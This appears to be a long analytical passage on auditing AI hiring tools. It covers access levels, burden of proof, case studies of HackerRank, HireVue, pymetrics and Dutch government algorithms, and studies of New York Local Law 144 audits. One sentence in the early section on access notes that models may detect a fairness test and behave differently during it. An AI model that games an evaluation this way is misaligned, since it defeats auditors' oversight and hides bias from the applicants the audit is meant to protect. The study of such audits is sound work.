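Researchers usually describe access to a model in terms of a box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as being able to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access adds the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). Grey-box access falls between the two, and might include the probabilities the model gave to different answers. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material, such as training data, source code, logs and documents. An auditor who verifies paperwork therefore has some outside-the-box access, even without submitting an application to the system.

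Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what an auditor can conclude from each type of access. They consider four:

- Training data may contain warning signs, such as very few women among the examples of successful hires. But developers can build models that behave quite differently from the same data.
- The training procedure includes the goal that the developers set for the model. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which had the unintended effect of amplifying emotional posts. An auditor who saw such a weighting could question it but could not predict its effects precisely.
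- The model's "skeleton" is its structure without the learned weights. It could reveal that the résumé software sorts applicants by occupation before it scores them, or that it applies a cut-off afterwards.
- The trained model is the only one of the four that lets an auditor establish how the finished system behaves.

Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access to the trained model is the minimum for a meaningful audit. It exposes fewer trade secrets than other forms of access, and the same test still works after the vendor rebuilds its software, as long as the input and output formats stay the same. They think it may be enough for New York City's Local Law 144 if the auditor knows what the real applicants are like, because the law concerns selection rates, not how the software produces them. But black-box tests cannot reveal what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice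 or how to fix a fault.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, calling for white-box and outside-the-box access as well. The two positions partly overlap, since Cen and Alur also accept that auditors will often need more than the minimum. The same dispute arises over audits of the most advanced general-purpose models.

Cen and Alur argue for black-box tests partly on the grounds that human recruiters can misreport their preferences to an auditor, whereas the results of testing an AI system are "guaranteed" to match its behaviour in practice. That claim now looks too strong, because models that detect a fairness test may behave differently during it, and a vendor could connect the auditor's account to a fairer version of the software. Cen and Alur do list manipulation as an open problem.

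Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with different levels of access to a model, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. In one task, the auditor used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate to measure how much the average predictions of small models differed between two groups. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. In another task, access to the internals was decisive because a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

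Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another. For example, a vendor that refuses to open up its model might allow several thousand more test applications instead. That would be a reasonable trade for measuring a gap in selection rates, but a poor one for catching manipulation. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to a full hiring product.

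### The burden of proof

The conclusion an auditor reaches also depends on the starting presumption. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps to an initial presumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose a law tolerated a gap in selection rates of up to five percentage points. An auditor who presumed compliance would begin with

H₀: |p₁ − p₂| ≤ 0.05

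where p₁ and p₂ are the true selection rates of the two groups.

The vendor hands over records for 50 men and 50 women. The software selected 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, a gap of 12 points. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 29 points. The auditor cannot rule out a gap of five points or less, so the software passes. With the same rates for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the interval would be about 8 to 16 points, and the software would fail. A vendor that expects bad results therefore has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

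If the law presumed that the software was biased until the vendor proved otherwise, vendors of fair software would want to supply more data rather than less. Even software that selected 30 per cent of both groups would fail on 100 records, because the margin of error would be 18 percentage points either way. With 2,000 records, the margin would narrow to 4 points and the software would pass.

Local Law 144 leaves this choice open. The city's rules refer to a "statistically significant" audit but don't state what the auditor should presume. Cen and Alur point out that a significant result can overturn a presumption but cannot confirm one. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer with perfectly fair software could collect records for years and get a significant result only by chance.

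### Five faults

The table below compares a process audit with a technical test for five possible faults in the résumé software. Here, a process audit means indirectly verifying the vendor's bias figures, governance and risk assessment, and a technical test means submitting test applications or doing a new analysis of hiring records.

| Fault | Process audit | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| The software's scores are biased | Finds it only if the vendor measured that bias and kept the results | Finds it if the tester varies the right trait, or if the records include it |
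| The vendor calculated its impact ratio wrongly | Usually finds it, because the auditor traces records and watches a rerun | Misses the mistake itself, though a fresh calculation would give a conflicting figure |
| An employer set a cut-off that removes far more women | Often misses it, because the vendor's documents may cover only the default setting | Finds it in that employer's records, but misses it in a test at the default setting |
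| Nobody is in charge of bias | Finds it, because interviews and minutes reveal who does what | Misses it, because scores contain no information about responsibility |
| Nobody considered a particular harm | Usually misses it, because the auditor starts from the vendor's own list | Misses it in a fixed paired test, but may find it through open-ended querying or in the records |

Two audits can both miss a problem with the employer's cut-off. The vendor can truthfully say that its scores are acceptable at the default cut-off, and the employer that it bought software with a published audit. Cen and Alur note that Local Law 144's rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, so an auditor could reasonably leave out the employer's cut-off.

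Barcelona is an example of the last fault. The agency shortlisted candidates with degrees and other higher qualifications at rates 40 to 42 per cent lower than the rate for candidates who had only finished secondary school. Women made up 58 to 62 per cent of several of the more educated groups, so this hurt them more than men. The reason may be innocent, since many of the vacancies may have been entry-level jobs. But a risk assessment that listed the usual worries about hiring software would probably not include a penalty for education.

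### The case for verification and the case against

Lam and colleagues and BABL AI argue that indirect verification costs less, needs no integration with the client's systems, and keeps auditors from judging their own tests. BABL AI also mentions reduced liability for the auditor, which does not benefit the people who rely on the audit.

The argument from cost is strongest for the risk assessment, which can involve weeks of interviews with applicants and recruiters, but it is weak for the impact ratio. An auditor who already has the vendor's exported file can recalculate the ratios in an afternoon without connecting to anyone's systems. Paired tests need only an account. Getting suitable data is often harder. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026), Brown, BABL AI's chief executive, writes that most vendors come to the company with little or no demographic information about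 applicants. Verification does not remove that problem, because the vendor also needs the data to calculate a ratio.

Auditors who design a test may well be slow to notice its flaws. Vohra and Ravikiran found that wording seemed to affect ratings in their own test only because the groups had seen different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank from 0.32 rating points to 0.01. An audit firm can deal with this problem without leaving the testing to the company that sells the software. It can have a second team review the first team's work, or publish its test materials, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, so that outsiders can repeat the test.

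The main objection to verification is that the auditor sees only what the auditee chose to measure. A vendor that measures only sex and race can report both accurately, and an auditor who checks its figures will not discover that the software rejects most people over 55. A direct tester could find this out by submitting the same résumé with different graduation dates. Verification also requires records. Barcelona Activa had no record of the search terms its analysts used or of their reasons for rejecting anyone, so an auditor who asked for those documents would have found none.

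BABL AI's audit reports spell out the division of labour. *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), BABL AI's July report on one hiring model, makes the client responsible for ensuring that the bias testing meets the criteria and that its documents are "free of misrepresentations". The report takes no position on whether the law covers the model.

The company now seems to accept much of the objection. It sells both kinds of audit, and Brown calls the direct kind "the more thorough path" and says it gives regulators and large customers stronger evidence of due diligence. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 argument that auditors who do their own testing lack the independence to judge it.

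### When a hybrid is better

Lam and colleagues allow auditors to combine the two approaches, which will often be the best choice for hiring software. A direct test can establish that the software disadvantages a group, while documents and interviews can help explain why and identify who has the authority to change the software. Bogen similarly concludes that no single scope of inquiry or degree of independence can serve every purpose in AI assessments. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not emerge in controlled tests.

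A hybrid is most useful when a vendor has too many systems for an auditor to test them all. Suppose the vendor sells 40 scoring models and has reported a misleading impact ratio for eight of them. An auditor could verify the paperwork for all 40 and test five at random. The chance that those five include at least one of the eight is about 69 per cent, and testing ten raises it to about 92 per cent. The auditor has to choose the models, and the vendor should not learn which ones until it has submitted its figures for all 40.

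Direct testing is also worth the extra cost when the vendor has a strong reason to hide a bad result, or when a mistake would affect a large number of applicants. If the auditor suspects manipulation, more test applications may not be enough, and the auditor may need to inspect the code or the model, as outside researchers did in their audit of the hiring-assessment company pymetrics. For a single employer with one tool and complete records, the auditor can simply calculate the ratios from those records. Verification alone is easiest to defend for matters that testing the software cannot reveal, such as whether anyone is responsible for addressing bias.

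## Case reports of individual audits

Four published audits show how auditors have worked in practice. In 2024 BABL AI verified the bias testing of two anti-cheating tools from HackerRank, which sells online coding tests to employers. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, reviewed part of HireVue's interview software in spring 2020. That summer, computer scientists at Northeastern University examined the source code of pymetrics, a start-up that assessed job applicants with games. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, published its assessment of nine algorithms in official use. The three older audits are now dated, because HireVue and pymetrics have since changed and the Dutch police have retired one of the nine algorithms.

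| | HackerRank | HireVue | pymetrics | Dutch government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | HackerRank | HireVue | pymetrics, through a grant to the university | No client; the Court is publicly funded |
| Criteria | BABL AI's own, built on Local Law 144 | Stakeholders' concerns and the four-fifths rule | pymetrics' claim to meet the four-fifths rule | The Court's published framework |
| Access | Documents, staff, samples of test data | Documents and staff | Source code, data, documents, staff | Documents and most of the models |
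| Result | Pass on every criterion | "Work as advertised" on fairness | Pass | Three met the framework, six did not |
| Left out | Age, disability, accuracy of the flags | Custom assessments, proof that fixes were made | Job performance, combinations of race and sex | Tests of outcomes for bias |

### HackerRank's two passes

HackerRank's plagiarism detector analyses how a candidate writes code during a test and flags behaviour that suggests outside help. HackerRank ran the bias test itself, and BABL AI audited it using its usual mix of documents, interviews, observation and samples. In BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024), the lead auditor concludes that HackerRank prepared its testing and results "in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". This opinion covers HackerRank's testing, and the auditors state separately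 that they did not certify the system as "bias-free".

The auditors also declare that they meet two definitions of independence, one from ForHumanity and one from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that restricts what else accountants may sell to the companies they audit. They add that payment of the fee "is unrelated to the decision rendered". They do not say how large the fee was or whether HackerRank bought anything else from BABL AI.

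HackerRank treated not being flagged as the favourable outcome. The software left 79.8 per cent of 3,732 men and 78.4 per cent of 2,112 women unflagged, so the women's impact ratio was 0.98, close to parity. But it flagged about one candidate in five, and the report has no estimate of how many of those people had cheated, so an honest applicant cannot tell how likely a false accusation is. False accusations could also be more common in one group than in the other, even though the flagging rates are similar.

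The figures for race contain several errors. One table lists 1,070 black applicants, but the next lists 807 black men and 807 black women with identical rates, probably because someone copied the men's row. The figures for white and Asian applicants seem to be swapped between the two tables. The first lists 1,184 Asian applicants, 83.5 per cent of them unflagged, and the second lists 1,621, about 77 per cent of them unflagged. The impact ratio for black applicants should be 0.886, not 0.866. Someone may have introduced these errors when turning the report into a page on HackerRank's help site. The ratios that a reader can correct all stay above 0.8, but the page gives no reliable rate for black women and leaves unclear whether the software flags one in six Asian applicants or nearly one in four.

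HackerRank had no self-reported data on candidates' race and sex, so it used open-source software to guess both from their names. It ran the test in May 2023, fourteen months before the auditors signed their opinion. The report gives no start date for the audit, so readers cannot tell whether the test met BABL AI's one-year limit or needed the exception to it. The auditors describe the data's limitations in an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that accountants use to draw attention to something without changing their conclusion.

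The second tool takes webcam pictures during a test and flags candidates who are missing from most of them or who seem to have someone with them. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), HackerRank tested it on FairFace, a public collection of face photographs from Flickr, instead of pictures of candidates. The software found the face every time, so every group has a rate of 1.000. That was an easy test, since a candidate who leans out of view in a dim room is much harder to detect than a face in one of these photographs. The published rates also cover only the check for a missing face. Another check looks for different faces at different times. It could mistake one candidate for two, but single photographs of strangers would not reveal that error. The auditors passed this tool on every criterion too.

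HackerRank leaves both tools off unless a customer turns them on. In an FAQ updated in August 2025, it tells customers that Local Law 144 probably applies if they reject flagged candidates automatically, and probably doesn't if a flag is one factor among many. By then the two audits were more than a year old, too old for an employer to rely on under the law. The FAQ still describes test data as a solution "for this first year" and says HackerRank expects customers to supply their own records later. HackerRank may have commissioned newer audits since.

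### HireVue and the ethical matrix

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes an audit of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA did not begin the audit with a list of criteria. HireVue's software used candidates' webcam answers and game performance to score them on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and then ranked them. The employer invited the highest-ranked to an interview, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

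ORCAA's staff asked people with a stake in the software, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" They spoke to HireVue's own teams, one of its customers, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA lists no individual candidates among them. It arranged the answers in an "ethical matrix", a grid that pairs each group of stakeholders with each type of concern. One square might contain the concern that recording a video disadvantages people with speech disorders. ORCAA and HireVue went through the grid together to find the concerns that would be a "dealbreaker" for somebody, and HireVue drew up a list of tasks for each. The published report describes the main concerns but leaves out the grid, so readers cannot see which concerns the two companies set aside.

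This method led to a discovery that an overall impact ratio would probably have missed. HireVue's software sent about 5 per cent of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this share differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and began to score them automatically, which closed the gap in referrals. The change may not have helped the candidates, because someone whose short answer once went to a human reviewer may now get a low score. ORCAA gives no figures on this.

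ORCAA acknowledged that its review was "not a comprehensive audit", that it excluded the assessments HireVue builds for particular employers, and that it relied on HireVue's word about which fixes were complete. HireVue chose the use case. ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a difficult one, and warned that the use case was not necessarily representative of the business. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a think-tank paper that compares this audit with the one at pymetrics, adds that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly.

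The dispute began when HireVue announced the result in January 2021. ORCAA had written, "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to the ready-made assessments it had reviewed. In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced the word "The" with its own name in brackets, which made the finding seem to cover the company's whole range. In a copy of the release, HireVue also describes the audited case as "a representative use case", which contradicts ORCAA's warning. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) recounts how several technology publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report public, but Brookings objected that readers had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to see it. The report is now openly available on HireVue's website.

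At about the same time, HireVue announced that it was dropping facial analysis. Its chief executive said that even for jobs with a lot of customer contact, nonverbal signals added only about 4 per cent to the model's predictive accuracy, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The audit deserves little credit for this change, because HireVue had begun removing those features before ORCAA began it.

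Later audits of HireVue addressed narrower questions. In April 2021, HireVue published an organisational psychologist's report on the evidence behind its assessments (HireVue, 2021). HRTech Cube's *HireVue Leads Industry in Fair And Ethical Hiring Practice* reports that HireVue then hired DCI Consulting, a compliance firm, to audit its algorithms under the proposed rules for Local Law 144. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes outside audits of the company's tools as routine.

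### Reading pymetrics' code

The Northeastern team had much more direct access to the software. pymetrics built a separate model for each employer. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's best workers played twelve games, and pymetrics trained the model to distinguish their play from that of a wider pool. Applicants who played like the best workers got high scores. pymetrics claimed that every model met the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, and the auditors set out to test that claim.

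In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain how they tried to stay independent while pymetrics funded their audit. The company paid a grant to the university instead of fees to the auditors, in full and before it saw the findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from pymetrics. After giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, they could publish anything except its code, data and internal manuals. According to Wilson's *Algorithm Audits*, the contract and budget are public, as is the lead auditor's promise not to work for a competitor of pymetrics. That promise protects pymetrics' secrets, but it doesn't stop an auditor from hoping for more work from pymetrics.

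pymetrics supplied eight "notebooks", files in which its data scientists combine code with results. One was a blank template and seven came from finished projects for employers. pymetrics itself drew five of the seven at random and added one in which the employer had asked for extensive changes. The last came with the full data. The auditors had to assume that these files were genuine, though they also watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the process matched. They investigated five questions:

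1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for both sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
2. Did the models use race or sex as inputs? They did not. pymetrics used that information only to test finished models.
3. Could a dishonest employer get a biased model through? The auditors fed in manipulated data about the employer's best workers, but every route through the code led to the bias test.
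4. Could a pymetrics employee release an untested model? Nothing in the software prevented it. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
5. Did the treatment of missing data distort the test? Some groups had more missing data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value. The auditors filled them in other ways and repeated the test, and the model still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

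The fourth answer depended on access to code and staff, because test applications alone could not have revealed that only a checklist prevented an untested model from being used on real applicants. The fifth answer may not apply to selective employers. Customers of pymetrics usually set their cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, but they could change them, and the auditors did not claim that the model would pass for an employer who wanted only the top tenth.

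Wilson, Mislove and colleagues audited pymetrics and conclude in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which they wrote without the company, that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the audit's limits. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. As computer scientists, they also did not judge whether the games measured anything relevant to the job, so a game unrelated to the work could still have passed. An applicant might well consider job relevance the most important question. pymetrics showed the auditors confidential studies of its games, and they urged the company to publish the results.

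The audit also excluded combinations of race and sex. pymetrics was interested in them, but worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators did not require could lead to a legal dispute. New York's Local Law 144 has since required bias audits to include these combinations.

Brookings considered this audit much more thorough than ORCAA's and thought it relevant that the academics had other sources of income. Ryan Carrier, the head of ForHumanity, dismissed both, arguing in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that such reports are not audits without common standards. ForHumanity certifies auditors, so it would gain from a stricter use of the word "audit".

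pymetrics has since become part of Harver, another hiring-software company, whose website hosts a pymetrics white paper (2023). In July 2025 BABL AI audited Harver's Soft Skills Platform under Local Law 144, though it is unclear how much of pymetrics' system survives in that product. In its introduction to the public summary, Harver writes that the findings ensure "that our tools are fair and unbiased". A pass on BABL AI's criteria does not support that, any more than ORCAA's review supported HireVue's press release.

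### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit chose its own audit subjects and had no client. It had set out its criteria in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), after consulting government organisations. The criteria cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as limits on who can change the code. Ethical principles apply to all four areas. The Court explains in *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the full Dutch report, that an algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main elements.

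Three of the nine algorithms passed. One helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, and one alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong. All three are technically simple. The other six failed. The algorithms for rent benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses failed mainly because of weak IT controls. A police system that forecast where crime would occur, a search tool for migration records, and software that checked passport photographs had problems in several areas.

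Auditors can find some faults without running any tests, as with the passport software. The agency that used it had outsourced its development without clear terms about how it should work, and did not know which features of a photograph it took into account. The agency could not have found out by checking the software whether it rejected more photographs of people from one ethnic group. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court's English summary, also notes that the agency had not assessed the consequences for data protection.

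In most of the nine cases, nobody had checked for bias. The Court could not rule out that the algorithms discriminated, but it did not conclude that any of them did. The justice minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in a written answer that the Court could not reach a conclusion on discrimination in the police system without looking deeper into the algorithm itself. Process audits usually have this weakness, even when the auditor is a state body with no commercial interest.

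The state secretary for digitisation promised to fix the shortcomings, but let the organisations keep using all six algorithms after their own experts had judged the risks under control for the time being. Some organisations disputed the findings. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The justice minister later told the Tweede Kamer (2022) that the Court had judged the police against Europe's general data protection law, when a separate Dutch law governs police data. That is a fair objection to the privacy score, but it does not affect the finding that the police failed to check for bias.

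Two years later the Court examined AI use across central government. It counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested, and found that about half had no proper risk assessment and only 5 per cent appeared in the official register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The police began to phase out their crime-forecasting system on 1 December 2025. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry attributes the decision to a regular police evaluation, so there is little basis for crediting an audit from more than three years earlier. The public heard little until a newspaper reported in February 2026 that the police had quietly dropped the system, which led to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026).

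### Why four cases give no failure rate

Reports like these let outsiders check an audit's scope, its method and the exact wording of its conclusion. Readers could catch HireVue's altered quotation and the impossible totals in HackerRank's tables this way. The reports don't show how often audits find faults, because the audited tools were not a random sample. HireVue and pymetrics volunteered when, according to ORCAA, most companies had no independent audit. The Court deliberately looked for algorithms likely to have problems, and warned that its results did not support a general conclusion about the government.

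The way auditors publish their results also skews the available evidence. In the method that BABL AI appends to the HackerRank reports, the auditor writes the report and certifies the system if the client passes. A failed audit might leave no public record, so a collection of such reports could consist entirely of passes even if many tools had failed. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) counted every audit that employers had published for New York, which gives a broader view but still leaves out unpublished audits.

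## What the published New York audits show

New York City keeps no public register of the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires. Employers post summaries on their own websites, and two groups of researchers have searched for them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, reported on how well the city had enforced the law.

### How few employers published an audit

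For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits the way a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students looked up 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They searched each employer's website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page but did not apply for jobs. The researchers checked what the students had flagged, and emails to the employers turned up two more audits.

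The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about an automated tool. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had an audit online.

That figure doesn't represent New York employers in general. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also included some employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which probably raised the rate.

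Wright and colleagues do not accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law. They call the situation "null compliance", by which they mean that the public cannot tell whether an employer without a visible audit or notice has broken the law or was never subject to it. They list seven possible explanations:

- The employer doesn't use an automated tool.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
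- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has had an audit and has chosen not to post it.
- It sends the notice to candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law by using a covered tool while it waits for an auditor, or it may not use a tool at all. The hardest case to judge is an employer that has decided its tool isn't covered, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Two employers could buy the same résumé-screening software, and only the one that lets the score outweigh everything else would need an audit. Outsiders can't see that weighting. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said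 it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for New York jobs.

Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. That would make a missing audit much better evidence of a violation. It would also require employers that barely look at the score to pay for audits of tools that hardly affect anyone.

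The published audits were of little use to applicants. Students who failed to find one had clicked through about 19 pages on average, and some employers had put the audits among privacy notices and diversity statements. The researchers judged that none of the reports explained its figures well enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

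### Impact ratios in 116 audits

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and four colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

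Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports from 31 organisations. One report can cover several tools or jobs, and they counted each of these as a separate audit, for a total of 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. More than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report they cite, but the law may not apply to much of that software.

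In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. When the researchers counted each audit's breakdowns by sex, by race and by both separately, 23 per cent of the breakdowns contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41 per cent of those cases, the low ratio reflected a non-white group doing worse than a white group. The rest had no clear pattern.

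Wright and colleagues had reported better results a year earlier. After duplicates were removed, their 18 reports came down to 13, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. (They put the share above the threshold at 96 per cent, but nine of 386 would make it nearly 98.) The two studies' findings are closer than they seem, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios while the later study counted audits. An audit with twenty ratios needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53 per cent.

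Chance alone can produce that one bad result. The city's categories give 14 combinations of race and sex. Suppose 50 people from each combination apply, and a tool gives every applicant the same 50 per cent chance of selection. The highest selection rate among the 14 groups will typically be about 62 per cent, so any group with a rate below about 50 per cent will have a ratio under 0.8, and around six groups will have rates that low. With 1,000 people in each group, a ratio under 0.8 would hardly ever occur. The 53 per cent therefore cannot be read as the share of tools that are biased. To estimate that share, someone would have to test each low ratio for significance and check the size of the group behind it.

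Some auditors also departed from the city's formula. Under that formula no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. Most of these were DCI Consulting's audits of HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI described aggregating the data in a way that sometimes compared groups against one that did not have the highest rate. This can make a disparity look smaller than it is.

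In other audits, a selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which number was wrong, so they recorded the figures as published.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the applicants the tool had assessed. The impact ratios exclude these applicants, who in several audits outnumbered those whose race and sex were known.

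Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. For a given group, let *a* be the number of known members whom the tool selected, *n* the number of known members who applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate then lies within these limits:

a ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit is this group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them instead. Dividing each limit by the highest group's selection rate gives bounds for the impact ratio.

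Suppose the résumé-screening software selected 80 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate is 0.40 and the men's is 0.45, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.89. The bounds are:

lower: 80 ÷ 250 = 0.32, and 0.32 ÷ 0.45 = 0.71

upper: 130 ÷ 250 = 0.52, and 0.52 ÷ 0.45 = 1.16

The reported ratio meets the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the true ratio could fall far short of it, or women could have done better than men.

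When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. The published figures therefore cannot rule out true values below 0.8 for these ratios, but the result does not show that such values are likely. As the researchers acknowledge, the method relies on an extreme assumption, since 50 people who skip a question about their sex are unlikely all to be women. It also gives very wide bounds for the smallest groups. If an audit has three known Pacific Islander applicants and 500 applicants whose race is unknown, the group's ratio could be almost anything.

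A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants resemble the known ones. Half of the known applicants in the example are women, so 25 of the 50 unknown people would be women. If the software rejected all 25, the women's selection rate would be 80 ÷ 225, or 0.36, and the ratio would be 0.79. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Across the published audits, this assumption reduces the share of lower bounds that fall below 0.8 from 70 to 28 per cent.

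Gerchick and colleagues preferred the extreme version partly because research suggests that people who withhold demographic data differ from those who provide it. That is a reason to doubt the 28 per cent figure, but it doesn't make 70 per cent a better estimate. The gap between the two figures mostly shows how much the estimate depends on people about whom the audits contain almost no information.

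Some of that information exists, because the tool assessed these applicants and the vendor or employer should know the outcomes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate of people with unknown race or sex and use it to narrow the bounds. If the software selected 20 of the 50, for example, the women's ratio would lie between 0.77 and 1.01 by the same method.

The true ratio could fall outside even the narrower range, because the method holds the other group's rate fixed. If the 20 selected applicants were all men and the 30 rejected ones were all women, the men's rate would rise to 110 of 220, or 0.50, and the women's would fall to 80 of 230, or 0.35. The ratio would then be 0.70, below even the original bound. To find the full range, an auditor would have to vary both rates at once.

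### Random scores, repeated results and unbroken passes

About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9 per cent used.

The city set no standard for test data, and some auditors used figures unrelated to the tool. In a 2024 audit of a tool from Landed, the applicants' scores came from a standard Python function that generates random numbers. If scores are random, about half of every group will be above the median, and all the impact ratios will be close to 1 in a large enough sample. The tool's treatment of real applicants can't change this result because the tool plays no part in the calculation.

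HackerRank's test of its webcam tool at least involved running the software, but the photographs were also so easy that the tool was unlikely to treat groups differently. For a useful test, the auditor would have to run the real system on data that resembles the people who apply, including their career breaks and foreign degrees.

Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Some appeared within a single report, under different cut-offs. Others appeared in reports posted by different employers. The researchers think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published some results from the same underlying analyses of HireVue tools. DCI Consulting carried out every audit that contained duplicates.

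Duplicate results can be legitimate. Four employers that pool their records will all get the same ratios. Wright and colleagues argue that two employers' reports should never match because each must add its own data, but that seems too strict for employers that share the whole pool. However, a reader cannot tell a shared pool from a copied result. A JetBlue applicant cannot learn from such a report how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants, or whether the data include any of them. Duplicates also mean that the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent pieces of evidence.

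Auditors and vendors often drew confident conclusions from this material. A dashboard for a tool from Beamery, a hiring-software company, marked every result green, although the audit had used only test data. Another vendor, Sense, wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but its public summary did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group.

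Gerchick and colleagues report that the auditor BABL AI declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They cite its 2023 and 2024 audits of a matching model from Eightfold, another hiring-software company. They found no published BABL AI audit that recorded a fail on any point.

BABL AI produced about seven of the 44 reports, and all of them were passes. This is only weak evidence that the firm is lenient, because it screens its clients and a failed audit may never become public. The passes given when most of the data was missing are more troubling, because selection doesn't explain them. A client can meet BABL AI's criteria using the few records it has, but most readers will take "pass" to mean that the tool treats applicants fairly, which nobody could know from a small and possibly unusual fraction of them. An accountant with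 so little evidence might have declined to give an opinion.

### How the city enforced the law

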